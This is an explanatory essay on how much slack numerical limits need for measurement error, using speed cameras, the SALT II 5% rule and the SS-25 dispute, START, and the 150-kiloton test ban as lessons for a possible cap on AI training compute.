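# Tolerance for measurement error in limits on AI computing power

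## Why a numerical limit needs slack

A numerical limit is a figure that some quantity may not exceed, such as 30 miles per hour on a street or a set number of missiles in an arsenal. Governments write such limits into traffic laws, pollution permits and arms control treaties, and they could write one into a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). An obvious quantity to limit is training compute, the total number of operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication, whereas FLOP/s measures a chip's speed. States might want to cap training compute because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, including at things governments fear, such as breaking into computer networks. Large training runs also need many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity,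 which outsiders have some chance of measuring.

Checking whether the parties keep to the cap requires measuring their computing power or, for training compute, estimating it, and the result will be somewhat wrong. The parties therefore have to agree in advance how far a reading may exceed the limit before anyone objects. Slack is any rule that lets a reading or a holding exceed a limit without counting as a breach. Too little slack leads inspectors to accuse parties that have complied, while too much lets a party stay slightly above the limit indefinitely.

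### Readings and true values

The true value of a quantity is what an error-free measurement would give, as Currie (1995) defines it for chemists in *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods including detection and quantification capabilities*. The reading is what the instrument shows. The error is the difference between the two, and it usually has two parts.

Someone who steps on a bathroom scale five times in a minute may see five slightly different weights. This variation is random error, and it averages out over many readings. If the scale shows two kilograms when empty, it also has a systematic error, which makes every reading two kilograms too high. Averaging a thousand readings does not remove it.

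The usual measure of the scatter is the standard deviation, σ. When random errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), about two-thirds of readings fall within one σ of their average and about 95% within two.

Suppose a limit is 100 units and measurements have normally distributed error with a σ of 10 and no systematic error. If inspectors object to every reading above 100, a party whose true value is exactly 100 has broken no rule but still has an even chance of being accused at each measurement. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the international guide to such decisions from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), calls this rule simple acceptance, or "shared risk". Officials who verify measuring instruments have used it, provided that twice the σ of the test is no more than a third of the error they permit in the instrument. An alarm line exactly on the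 limit can therefore work if the measurement is good enough, but it can hardly work with a σ of 10 on a limit of 100.

### False alarms and missed detections

Inspectors can go wrong in two ways. In a false alarm they flag a compliant party as exceeding the limit; in a missed detection they fail to flag a party that is above it. A smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast gives a false alarm, and one that stays silent while a sofa smoulders gives a missed detection. (Readers who turn to the guide should know that OIML uses "false positive" for wrongly accepting an item, which corresponds to a missed detection.)

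Suppose the limit is 100, measurement error has a standard deviation of 10, and the parties accept a 5% chance of a false alarm for a party exactly at the limit. On a bell curve, 5% of readings lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the true value, so the alarm threshold should be 100 + 1.645 × 10, or about 116.5.

A party that cheats its way to a true value of 116.5 now has readings that scatter evenly around the alarm line, and inspectors catch it half the time. One that goes only to 110 trips the alarm about one time in four. For inspectors to catch a party 95% of the time, its true value must lie a further 1.645σ above the line, so that only the lowest 5% of its readings fall short. That puts it at about 133. In general terms:

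- alarm line = limit + 1.645σ
- true value caught 95% of the time = alarm line + 1.645σ
- smallest excess reliably detected = 2 × 1.645σ = 3.29σ

The chemist Lloyd Currie, who also wrote the definitions above, set out this reasoning in 1968. *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, a retrospective from NIST, the US standards institute where he worked, describes how he applied eight published definitions of "detection limit" to the same measurement, a ten-minute count of a radioactive source. The resulting limits differed by a factor of nearly 1,000. Two negotiators who each promise to catch any "detectable" excess could mean amounts that differ by as much, unless they also agree on the two error rates.

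The 3.29σ figure holds only when the inspectors know the baseline well, as they do when a treaty states the limit as a number. If they must also measure the baseline, with the same scatter, the figure rises to 4.65σ, as NIST reports. They would have to do this to check a promise to stay below last year's measured level. In the example, they could then reliably detect only an excess of at least 46.5 units.

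Can the inspectors do better by moving the alarm line? They can lower either error rate, but OIML is explicit that this comes at the cost of raising the other. For the limit of 100 and the σ of 10, the trade looks like this:

| Alarm line | False alarms, true value 100 | Missed detections, true value 116.5 | Missed detections, true value 133 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 112.8 | 10% | 36% | 2% |
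| 116.5 | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 123.3 | 1% | 75% | 17% |
| 130.9 | 0.1% | 93% | 42% |

A government that is very worried about false accusations might choose the false-alarm rate in the bottom row, one in a thousand. It would then fail to detect a party one-third over the limit about four times in ten.

Better measurement reduces both false alarms and missed detections. If σ is halved to 5 and the alarm stays at 116.5, the false alarms at 100 and the missed detections at 133 both drop from 5% to about 0.05%. Alternatively, the inspectors can keep the 5% rates and lower the alarm to 108.2, which raises the chance of catching a party at 116.5 from 50% to 95%. Averaging four independent readings is enough to halve σ, because the scatter of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings.

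That works only for random error. If the instrument has a systematic error of +8 units, a party at exactly 100 trips the 116.5 alarm 20% of the time instead of 5%. If the inspectors, unaware of the fault, average four readings and tighten the alarm to 108.2, the false alarm rate climbs to about 48%, because the average is more precise but still 8 units too high. The procedures in OIML's guide assume that every recognised and significant systematic effect has already been corrected. Currie goes further and argues that random and systematic error should never be combined into one figure, though he notes that a rival international convention expresses both as standard deviations. His caution seems right for a treaty, because an accuracy of "plus or minus 10%" could mean either kind of error, and the two need different remedies.

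The 5% is the chance that a party exactly at the limit sets off the alarm. It is easily mistaken for the share of accusations that are wrong, which depends on how far the parties' true levels are from the limit. OIML gives the example of a factory where 90 of every 100 electrical resistors are good. A deliberately strict test rejects 16 of the 100, including 7 good ones, so 44% of the rejections are mistakes. Similarly, if twenty states are each exactly at a limit of 100 and the alarm is set at 116.5, each round of measurement produces one accusation on average, and every accusation is false. A state that keeps to 90 would set off the alarm about once in 250 rounds.

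### Forms of slack

The ten units this last state gives up are a guard band, a margin kept on the safe side. A party can keep one by aiming below the limit, and lawmakers can create one by setting the legal limit below the level that matters. A car's speedometer can provide a similar margin. The law does not allow it to read low, as evo's *UK Police speed camera tolerances explained* mentions, so a driver who holds the needle on the limit is travelling at or under it. OIML uses "guard band" for margins on both sides of a limit, but the two serve opposite purposes, so separate names are clearer.

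A tolerance band is a stated margin around a limit within which inspectors do not treat a measured excess as a violation. Speed cameras are an everyday example. In 2024 the Metropolitan Police in London set their camera thresholds at the speed limit plus 10% plus 2 mph, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and 79 mph in a 70 mph zone.

Measurement error explains only part of London's 9 mph band. OIML calculates that police using a radar with a σ of 2%, on a road with a limit of 100 km/h, could ticket drivers measured at 107 km/h or more and be 99.9% sure that each had been speeding. For the same radar, σ at 70 mph is 1.4 mph, less than a sixth of the London band. Most of the band must therefore serve some other purpose, such as sparing drivers from staring at the dial. The band does not change the legal limit. Leicestershire Police say that the national tolerances do not make 35 mph acceptable in a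 30 mph zone, and that an officer may still act on a lower speed, allowing only for the device's error.

Drivers may treat the enforcement threshold as the real speed limit. Eight British police forces refused to disclose their thresholds for fear of encouraging speeding, according to Road Safety GB's *FOI request reveals tolerance of UK speed cameras*. London's police had earlier allowed drivers a margin of 10% plus 3 mph. When they cut it by 1 mph, RAC's *Tougher speeding rules could lead to thousands more drivers being caught* warned of legal action against thousands more people, although the speed limit had not changed.

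A counting rule avoids measurement by assigning an agreed number to each object. A lift's "8 persons" limit, for example, assigns everyone the same weight, so nobody has to step on a scale. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, described a military example in a December 1987 speech, preserved in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). American and Soviet negotiators had agreed to credit each type of heavy bomber with a fixed number of cruise missiles, regardless of how many it could carry or was carrying. The slack is the difference between the credited and actual loads. Nitze warned that a treaty could look equal but be unequal if its rules undercounted weapons that mainly one side owned.

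Finally, a de minimis allowance exempts very small amounts or sources from the rules. Customs officers apply one when they let a traveller through with two bottles of wine.

### Military significance

How much slack is acceptable depends on what the units are, so the arithmetic so far can't settle it. An excess of 33 units could be catastrophic or trivial. American officials faced this problem in the nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union. They used the standard of military significance, under which verification is sufficient if it would reveal a violation large enough to matter, and reveal it in time to respond.

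Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, dates the standard to the arms talks of the 1970s, when officials called a treaty that met it "adequately verifiable". Nitze relied on the same idea in the speech in the CIA file, where he defended the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. He conceded that the Soviets might hide a missile. Only inspections anywhere, at any time and with no right of refusal offered hope of ruling that out, and the US government did not want to grant Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States. But he argued that the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being detected, and that the missiles would not be a usable force without testing, trained troops and maintained bases.

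The standard ties slack to harm. In the running example, suppose an excess does no damage until the true value reaches 150. The parties can then put the alarm anywhere between 116.5 and 133.5 and keep both error rates at 5% or less, so a generous tolerance band reduces their security only a little. If damage begins at 120, an alarm at 116.5 misses a party at that level 36% of the time. The parties must then reduce σ to about 6, accept more errors, or create a guard band by lowering the legal limit. With a legal limit of 87 and an alarm at 103.5, a party at 87 faces a 5% risk of a false alarm and inspectors catch a party at 120 in 95% of cases, but every honest party gives up 13 units of permitted activity.

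A limit can have any amount of slack if exceeding it would do no harm. The extreme case is the Moscow Treaty of 2002 on American and Russian warheads, which had no verification provisions. Woolf recounts that the Bush administration did not worry about the military effect of a Russian violation, since it planned to reduce its own forces whatever Russia did.

Critics have long found the standard too lenient. Reagan's officials believed that the Soviet Union would break provisions even where it gained nothing militarily, and that the United States would be harmed politically if it let this pass. They asked for "effective" verification, which could also find those lesser violations, though Woolf judges that the two standards were much alike in practice. *The Verification Issue*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, disputes the assumption that violations are irrelevant when the secret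 advantage is small, and argues that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant. The political objection has some force against wide tolerance bands. A state that sits at 110 every year does little harm in any one year, but it triggers the alarm only about one year in four, and the cumulative effect of such small excesses over several years needs a separate calculation.

An excess may also be accidental. In a study of space arms control, Gleason (2024) lists ambiguous treaty language, honest misunderstanding and lack of capacity among the causes of noncompliance. He also says that effective verification need not find every instance quickly.

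A verification system must detect significant violations early enough to leave time for a response, and governments can be slow to respond. According to Gleason's chronology, the United States first raised its concerns about Russian compliance with the INF Treaty in May 2013, judged Russia in violation in July 2014, and withdrew in August 2019. That pace would be far too slow for a cap on training compute, because a training run takes weeks or months and the model would exist before anyone had confirmed the excess.

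## The SALT II five percent rule and the SS-25 missile

A limit is harder to check when the rule compares a new object with an old one, because an error in either estimate can look like a breach. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such a rule in the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, SALT II (1979). Each side could introduce one new type of light intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and any other ICBM it tested had to stay within 5% of an existing one. In 1983 the Soviet Union began testing a missile the Americans called the SS-25, and the two governments disagreed for years over whether it met the rule.

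### What counted as a new type

The treaty prohibited new missile types, which it defined as "types of ICBMs not flight-tested as of May 1, 1979", apart from the one light missile. Both sides kept improving their old missiles, so the negotiators had to settle how much change made a missile new. They did so in an agreed statement attached to the treaty. A missile was new if it differed from those already tested "in any one or more of the following respects":

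- the number of stages, the rocket sections that burn in turn and drop away
- the type of propellant, liquid or solid, in any stage
- the length
- the largest diameter
- the launch-weight, meaning the weight of the fully loaded missile
- the throw-weight

The number of stages and the type of propellant need no tolerance. For the other four properties, "different" meant "a difference in excess of five percent", so a missile 6% lighter or heavier than its predecessor counted as new. The final text allowed a weight reduction of more than 5% only if it came from carrying fewer warheads or decoys, with or without a reduction in propellant.

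Throw-weight is the useful load that a missile sends towards its targets. The treaty defined it as the combined weight of the reentry vehicles (the shells that carry the warheads down through the atmosphere), the bus (the mechanism that aims and releases them), and any decoys or other devices for getting past defences. A missile with more throw-weight can carry more warheads or heavier ones.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), an analysis by John Pike and Jonathan Rich, describes how negotiators arrived at the 5% figure. President Carter's officials first wanted to ban almost all changes to existing missiles, but the US Defense Department had modernisation plans and objected. It also became clear that aerial photography and remote monitoring would struggle to detect any change smaller than 5%, and in 1978 the delegations settled on that figure. On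 this account, 5% reflected what each side thought it could detect, and nobody had calculated how much growth would be dangerous.

The treaty was more careful about the one permitted new missile. It fixed that missile's reference values at the twenty-fifth launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, and later missiles had to stay within 5% of them. The drafters evidently knew that a missile's weight varies from test to test, because they allowed the values to differ by up to 10% across the last twelve of those launches. They set no reference values for the old missiles. The two sides' agreed database recorded how many weapons each side had, but not their weights.

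### Weighing a missile from a distance

SALT II did not give either side the right to weigh the other's missiles. Each relied on its own satellites, radars and listening posts, which the treaty called "national technical means". A photograph can show a missile's length and diameter but not its weight. According to Don Oberdorfer's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (Washington Post, 1986), Moscow would not disclose the specifications, so the United States calculated them by watching test flights and intercepting telemetry, the measurements that a test missile radios to the ground, usually on 40 to 60 channels.

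The calculation uses Newton's second law. An observer divides the force of the missile's motor by the missile's acceleration to get its mass. Radar tracking gives the acceleration. Telemetry can give it more directly, along with readings such as the pressure inside the motor, which help establish the force. A good time to do this is the end of the last stage's burn, when the propellant is nearly gone and little remains but the empty stage and the payload. The observer then subtracts the mass of the empty stage to get the mass of the payload.

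That subtraction magnifies the error. As an invented example, suppose the empty stage weighs 500 kg and the throw-weight is 1,000 kg, so the observer measures a total of 1,500 kg. A standard deviation of 3% on the total is 45 kg, or 4.5% of the throw-weight. If the observer also has to estimate the weight of the empty stage, with a standard deviation of 10%, that introduces a second error of 50 kg. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is about 67 kg, or 6.7% of the throw-weight, more than the treaty's 5%.

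Encrypted telemetry makes this worse, because the observer must then guess at quantities it could otherwise have read from the signal. The two governments agreed on a 5% limit but did not agree to share the data needed to apply it. The treaty allowed encryption except "whenever such denial impedes verification", and it left each side to judge when that was, as American negotiators conceded. A more precise rule would have required the United States to reveal which signals it could intercept. For several years, Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter had forbidden their negotiators even to mention telemetry.

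### The dispute over the SS-25

In late October 1982 the Soviet Union tested a missile with several warheads, the SS-24, and told the United States that this was its one new type. On 8 February 1983 it tested the SS-25 from the same site, without explaining its status. When the Americans asked, the Soviet Union replied that the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. This was at least possible, since both missiles had three stages, burned solid fuel and carried a single warhead. The argument therefore depended on measured size and weight, and above all on throw-weight.

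The SS-13 was a poor baseline. The Soviet Union tested it in the mid-1960s, had trouble with its guidance and motor, and deployed only 60. The United States never obtained complete data on its launch-weight or throw-weight, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Early data on the SS-25 were also limited. By March 1984 it had flown four or five times with much of its telemetry encrypted, and American surveillance ships near the impact area had reportedly been out of action for at least one flight.

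American officials nevertheless grew more certain. In early 1983 some said privately that the two missiles differed substantially, but in March, after a review by several agencies, Reagan said it was "difficult to establish and have hard and fast evidence" of a violation. In January 1984 the White House (1984) told Congress that the evidence was "somewhat ambiguous" and that the SS-25 was a "probable violation" of the new-type rule. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact* reported that by October 1985, when the Soviet Union had begun deploying the missile, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was calling the deployment "an unquestionable violation". Two months later a secret presidential directive, since released as the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), dropped the word "probable" and cited "convincing evidence gathered from nearly three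 years of Soviet testing".

Steven Miller, who taught defence studies at MIT, remarked in *SALT Shakers* (1985) that nobody had said publicly how far the SS-25 exceeded the limit. In 1986 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said that the SS-25 had 50% more throw-weight than the SS-13, ten times the permitted difference. Gertz (1986) described a government report that drew on more than 20 flight tests and called the SS-25 "a completely different missile".

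The Soviet government denied any breach. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the general staff, said in June 1986 that the Americans had underestimated the throw-weight of the SS-13 and overestimated that of the SS-25. His argument relied on technicalities that the US government rejected, and the Soviet government still would not release the specifications that could have settled the dispute.

The United States also made a second charge, about the weight of the SS-25's reentry vehicle. For a missile of an existing type with one warhead and a bus, the reentry vehicle had to weigh at least 50% of the throw-weight. The rule was meant to stop a party from building a single-warhead missile with spare capacity and adding warheads later. It applied only to existing types, so the Soviet defence against the first charge, that the SS-25 was an existing type, made the missile subject to this rule. American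 intelligence reportedly put the reentry vehicle at 40 to 50% of the throw-weight. The White House did not qualify its finding as "probable", although it rested on "the one test for which data are available". The Soviet Union replied that the true share exceeded 50% and hinted that the test missile had carried a light instrument package in place of the real reentry vehicle. Data from one flight could hardly rule that out, and the top of the American range already met the 50% minimum.

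Outside experts were unconvinced. The Federation of American Scientists held that there was no violation without conclusive evidence of a difference above 5%, though it expected a missile tested in 1983 to differ significantly from one designed in the mid-1960s. Miller wrote of the new-type charge that "the treaty is clear; the evidence is not." Both assessments predate the 50% figure, so they are weaker evidence against the later American case than against the finding of January 1984. A presidential compliance report of March 1993 still treated the SS-25 as a violation. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, criticises that report's scholarship but considers the SS-25 charge one of its most clear-cut.

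Pike and Rich thought the breach did not matter. They judged that the SS-25 could probably not carry an extra warhead even with a reentry vehicle at 40% of the throw-weight, and that a mobile missile with a single warhead was less threatening than the alternatives. The 1985 directive conceded that some Soviet violations had little apparent military significance, but argued that they could become precedents for worse ones if the United States let them pass.

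The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both governments had said they would respect it. In December 1985 the White House announced that it would keep to the terms after the treaty expired at the end of the month, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires* reported. In May 1986 Reagan decided to exceed the numerical limits. He cited "continuing Soviet noncompliance" and named two Soviet programmes, the SS-25 and the encryption of telemetry.

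It is less clear that they caused the decision. Reagan had complained of "serious flaws" in the treaty well before, and the launch of new Trident submarines was about to force the United States either to dismantle older missiles or to break the limits. The United States was also planning two new missiles, the MX and the Midgetman, as Soviet officials pointed out in Time's *A report on arms infractions*. American officials replied that the Midgetman did not yet break any rule because it was far from its first flight test. The United States could cite the SS-25 as a reason to leave the treaty, but it could also have cited the weak baseline to justify staying.

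### Five percent against the measurement error

The public findings of 1984 gave no margin of error for either missile, so nobody can compare the 5% directly with the American σ. We can still work out how small the error would have had to be. Suppose the Americans estimated both throw-weights with independent errors, each with standard deviation σ. The table gives the approximate chance that an unchanged missile would appear to differ by more than 5%, and the smallest real growth the Americans could detect while holding the false-alarm and missed-detection rates to 5% each.

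| σ of each estimate | Unchanged missile looks new | Smallest growth reliably caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04% | 10% |
| 2% | 8% | 14% |
| 5% | 48% | 28% |
| 10% | 72% | 52% |

The rule works as written only if both estimates are accurate to about 1 or 2%. Even then, the "any one or more" wording raises the chance of a false alarm, because a missile could fail on any of four measured properties. If the estimates of all four had independent errors of 2%, an unchanged missile would look new about 27% of the time. The negotiators could probably count on smaller errors for length and diameter. For throw-weight, and for an old missile with incomplete data, an error of 2% seems very optimistic. The 5% threshold was very probably smaller than the error of the measurement it relied on.

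The 5% was the growth that the treaty allowed, and it was also the only margin for measurement error. A party that modernised a missile with growth of 4.9% would have had almost an even chance of appearing to break the rule.

An error in the baseline alone can create a false breach or hide a real one. In the following examples, the old missile's true throw-weight is 1,000 kg, and inspectors know the new missile's throw-weight exactly.

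| Inspectors' estimate of the old missile | New missile | True difference | Apparent difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 kg | 1,040 kg | +4% | +6.1% | False alarm |
| 900 kg | 1,000 kg | 0% | +11.1% | False alarm |
| 1,100 kg | 1,000 kg | 0% | −9.1% | False alarm |
| 1,100 kg | 1,150 kg | +15% | +4.5% | Missed detection |

In the first row, a measurement error of only 2% makes a legal modernisation look like a violation. In the third row, an identical missile looks like a new type because its measured weight is too low. This could happen only because the rule covered decreases as well as increases.

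More tests of the SS-25 do little to reduce the error in comparing it with the SS-13. If a single test gives the SS-25's throw-weight with a random error of 10%, the average of 20 tests has an error of about 2%. But an error in the SS-13 estimate is systematic, so it is the same in every comparison. If that estimate also has a standard deviation of 10%, the 20 tests reduce the combined error only from 14% to about 10%. The new confidence expressed in the 1985 directive was based on three years of SS-25 tests, which could not by themselves improve the estimate for the SS-13. A treaty that capped the growth of a country's computing power relative to an estimate of what it owns today would have the same weakness.

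The 50% difference that the United States claimed is much harder to attribute to estimation error than a difference of 7% would be. Suppose the American estimates were 100 units for the SS-13 and 150 for the SS-25. For the SS-25 to be legal, the SS-13's true throw-weight would have to be at least 143, which means the American estimate was 30% too low. If the Americans had underestimated the SS-13 and overestimated the SS-25, as Akhromeyev alleged, an error of about 18% on each would be enough. Those errors are large but not absurd, given the incomplete data and the dispute over technicalities. Most likely, the SS-25 did exceed the 5% limit, but the United States could not prove it to a sceptic because the proof required a number that only Moscow had.

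### What START changed

The two governments signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991. It dealt with the baseline by having each side declare the throw-weight of its missiles in kilograms. It also specified what to weigh and when. For a missile whose last stage releases the warheads, for example, throw-weight was the weight of the payload and that entire stage, including its remaining propellant, at the first release.

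The declared figure, called the accountable throw-weight, was the greatest that a missile type had demonstrated in flight tests. For a new ICBM, it also had to be at least the heaviest load the missile could carry 11,000 km, so a side could not get a low figure by testing with a light load. The developer calculated this load itself, using agreed simplifications such as a spherical, non-rotating Earth. START disregarded the first seven test flights of a new type unless one of them carried a load that exceeded that of every later flight by more than 20% or 250 kg, whichever was less.

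This is close to a counting rule, since the parties argue about an agreed number rather than two rival estimates. If they disputed the declared value for a new type, or an increase in the value for any type, the declared value stood until a joint commission resolved the dispute. That prevents a deadlock over the baseline, but it favours whoever made the declaration, especially if the commission never reaches agreement. Each side still had to check the other's declarations with its own radars and listening posts. START made this easier by restricting the encryption of telemetry, and it required two pre-announced test flights of each new type.

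The treaty also widened the limit, allowing an existing type to gain up to 21% over its initial accountable throw-weight. A missile counted as a new type if it differed from every declared type in number of stages or propellant, by 10% or more in launch-weight or length, or by 5% or more in first-stage diameter. Extra throw-weight now made a missile a new type only if it reached 21% and came with a change of at least 5% in first-stage length, which is much easier to measure than a payload in flight. Only an increase in throw-weight counted. The Soviet delegation had asked for this rule during the SALT II talks, and American analysts had suspected a loophole for smaller missiles.

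START rounded declared throw-weights to the nearest 50 kg, which would have been unworkable under SALT II's 5% rule. Two missiles with throw-weights of 1,024 and 1,026 kg would be recorded as 1,000 and 1,050 kg, an apparent difference of 5% between nearly identical missiles. The rounding hardly matters against START's limit of 21%.

The wider limit made false accusations much less likely. If the baseline is declared and the estimate for the new missile has a σ of 5%, an unchanged missile would appear to have grown by 21% about once in 75,000 estimates. Under SALT II, it would have looked new about half the time. But the wider limit also lets a party legally add a fifth to a missile's throw-weight, and inspectors with the same σ can reliably catch only growth of about 37% or more, compared with 28% under SALT II. If the American figure of 50% was right, the SS-25 would have exceeded either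 limit.

According to Hafemeister, Secretary of State James Baker told the Senate in 1992 that verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations" too small to threaten American security immediately. START measured growth from the initial accountable throw-weight, so a party could use the treaty's wide allowance only once. If each modernisation had become the baseline for the next, the limit would have been a poor defence against such patterns, since two permitted increases of 20% compound to 44%.

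## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

A limit stated as a fixed number avoids the baseline problem of the SS-25, but inspectors can still measure incorrectly if they calibrated their method somewhere else. This happened with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 3 July 1974. It limited underground nuclear weapon tests to a yield of 150 kilotons (a kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). Timerbaev (2007) recounts in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the negotiators left the number blank in the draft so that Nixon and Brezhnev could settle it at their summit.

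The United States estimated the yields of Soviet tests from ground vibrations recorded thousands of kilometres away. It converted these measurements into kilotons with a formula based largely on explosions in Nevada. Without correction, the formula overestimated Soviet yields by a factor of about three.

### One or two slight breaches a year

Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so a device meant to produce 150 kilotons may produce 160. A presidential directive of June 1974 therefore let American negotiators accept up to two slight, unintended breaches a year. Ambassador Walter Stoessel reached an oral understanding with the Soviets that October, and the two governments discussed it again in the spring of 1976. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States told the Soviet Union that it would make the wording public.

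Under the text sent to the Senate with the treaty in July 1976, neither country would treat one or two slight, accidental breaches of the limit in a year as a violation by the other. Such breaches would still be "a cause for concern", and either side could ask for consultations. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's scientific advisory office, the Office of Technology Assessment, reproduces the text.

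Fred Iklé, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, learned of the oral understanding more than a year after Stoessel reached it. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, Iklé (1976) called it "too loose" and asked for tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment. Scowcroft replied in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, keeping the understanding without these changes and telling Stoessel not to commit the United States to accepting breaches of any particular size. The administration was to tell the Senate that it would review each Soviet breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

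Leaving "slight" undefined had some merit. If the two sides had written down 165 kilotons, designers might have treated 165 as the limit, much as drivers may treat a speed camera's threshold as the speed limit. But without a definition, nobody could say whether a test at 175 kilotons was a slight breach to discuss or a violation.

Scowcroft also decided that the United States would keep testing at design yields up to 150 kilotons, and that it would draw no distinction between design yield and actual yield. The second decision made the first risky, because a test designed for exactly 150 kilotons has an even chance of breaching the limit if actual yields are as likely to come out above the design as below it. A country that fires six such tests in a year has about a two-in-three chance of more than two breaches. It could avoid most breaches by leaving a margin, or guard band, between the design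 yield and the limit. If yields scatter around the design with a standard deviation of 10% (an invented figure), designing for 130 kilotons cuts the chance of a breach to about 6% per test.

The understanding allowed for errors in building the bomb but not in measuring its yield. Yet an American seismologist who estimated a yield of 170 kilotons could not tell which kind of error had produced the figure.

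### From seismic magnitude to yield

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which are pressure waves that travel through the body of the Earth. Seismologists measure their amplitude, correct it for distance and take the logarithm, which gives the magnitude *m*. A wave ten times larger raises *m* by one. Magnitude and yield *Y*, in kilotons, follow a relationship of the form

m = a + b log Y

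where log is the logarithm to base 10, and *a* and *b* come from explosions of known yield. The US government kept its own constants secret. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published a version for large explosions in Nevada, log Y = 1.25m − 4.95. Rearranged, this is m = 3.96 + 0.8 log Y, so *b* is 0.8 and a 150-kiloton test in Nevada has a magnitude of about 5.7.

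Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude produces a large error in estimated yield. An error of Δm multiplies the estimate by 10^(Δm/b). If *b* is 0.8, an error of 0.2 multiplies it by about 1.8, so a 150-kiloton test would be estimated at about 267 kilotons. An error of 0.35 multiplies it by about 2.7, which gives an estimate of about 411 kilotons.

Seismologists state the accuracy of a yield as a factor of uncertainty. They multiply and divide the estimate by the factor, and the true yield should lie between the two results in 95 cases out of 100. The Office of Technology Assessment gave these figures in 1988 for explosions above 50 kilotons:

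| Method | Factor | 95% range for an estimate of 150 kt |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic, official US figure for Soviet tests | 2 | 75–300 kt |
| Seismic, several wave types, Soviet site not calibrated | 1.5 to 1.6 | 94–240 kt at 1.6 |
| Seismic, several wave types, calibrated site | 1.3 | 115–195 kt |
| Measurement of the shock wave at the site | 1.3 (claimed) | 115–195 kt |
| Chemical analysis of the radioactive debris | 1.1 | 136–165 kt |

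Combining wave types reduces the uncertainty in yield estimates because their random errors are largely independent. For tests in Nevada, the uncertainty was a factor of 1.45 using P waves alone, and 1.74 and 2.13 using two other measures. A weighted average of all three reduced it to 1.33. The same averaging could not reduce the uncertainty for Soviet tests below a factor of about 1.5, because nobody had calibrated the Soviet site.

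The 95% confidence level is a convention, and choosing a different level changes how accurate the same instrument appears. If a method is accurate to within a factor of two at 95% confidence, its range for a 150-kiloton test at 50% confidence is 118 to 191 kilotons. That is almost the same as the range for a factor of 1.3 at 95%. The official standard also changed. In 1974 American officials considered a factor of two adequate, but they were using 90% confidence, which is equivalent to a factor of about 2.5 at 95%. By 1988 the Reagan administration was asking for a factor of 1.3, and many people noticed that this was exactly the accuracy its preferred on-site method was supposed to achieve.

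### A formula calibrated in Nevada

The rock deep beneath the Nevada test site is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of a passing P wave. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the waves well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan. Seismologists call this difference the bias and must subtract it from the magnitude of a Soviet test before applying the Nevada formula.

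They could estimate the bias without Soviet help, because an explosion also creates waves that travel along the surface and mostly miss the hot rock. Evernden and Marsh calculated yields for 33 Soviet tests from both kinds of wave, and the P waves gave yields three to four times larger. They put the bias for the Kazakh site at about 0.45. A separate method, based on P-wave travel times, gave the same value. Analysis of the waves' frequencies reportedly gave 0.35, with a possible error of 0.1.

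The US government made no correction for this effect until 1977, although Defense Department studies had shown it in the early 1970s. The government then adopted a bias of 0.2. Evernden and Marsh say this value was "decreed by bureaucratic fiat" when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40. Panels of government-funded seismologists kept recommending a larger value, and the government raised it several times over the following decade.

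A correction of 0.2 magnitude units still left a large systematic error. If the true bias was 0.45, the remaining 0.25 roughly doubled every yield estimate, so a 150-kiloton test appeared to be 308 kilotons. With a true bias of 0.35, the same test appeared to be about 231 kilotons. An inspector could make the same kind of mistake by estimating a foreign data centre's computation from its electricity use with a conversion factor measured at home.

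### "Likely" violations

In the same years as the SS-25 charge, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit. Its March 1987 report to Congress said a number of Soviet tests constituted "a likely violation of legal obligations". Proponents of the charge estimated the largest tests at 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear test detection*.

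Seismologists outside the government disagreed. In *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, Sykes and Cifuentes (1984) used surface waves to calibrate the P-wave formula for the Kazakh site. They concluded that the seven largest Soviet explosions of 1976 to 1982 were nearly identical in size, at close to 150 kilotons, which is roughly what one would expect if the government was designing its bombs to the limit. Sykes and colleagues later estimated, using a bias of 0.35, that the six largest Kazakh tests of 1976 to 1986 averaged 153 kilotons based on P waves alone, or 150 with surface waves included.

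The Office of Technology Assessment reported that, depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above 150 kilotons. The same method put about as many American tests above the limit. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, one of the two main American weapons laboratories, studied the whole pattern of Soviet tests and found it consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

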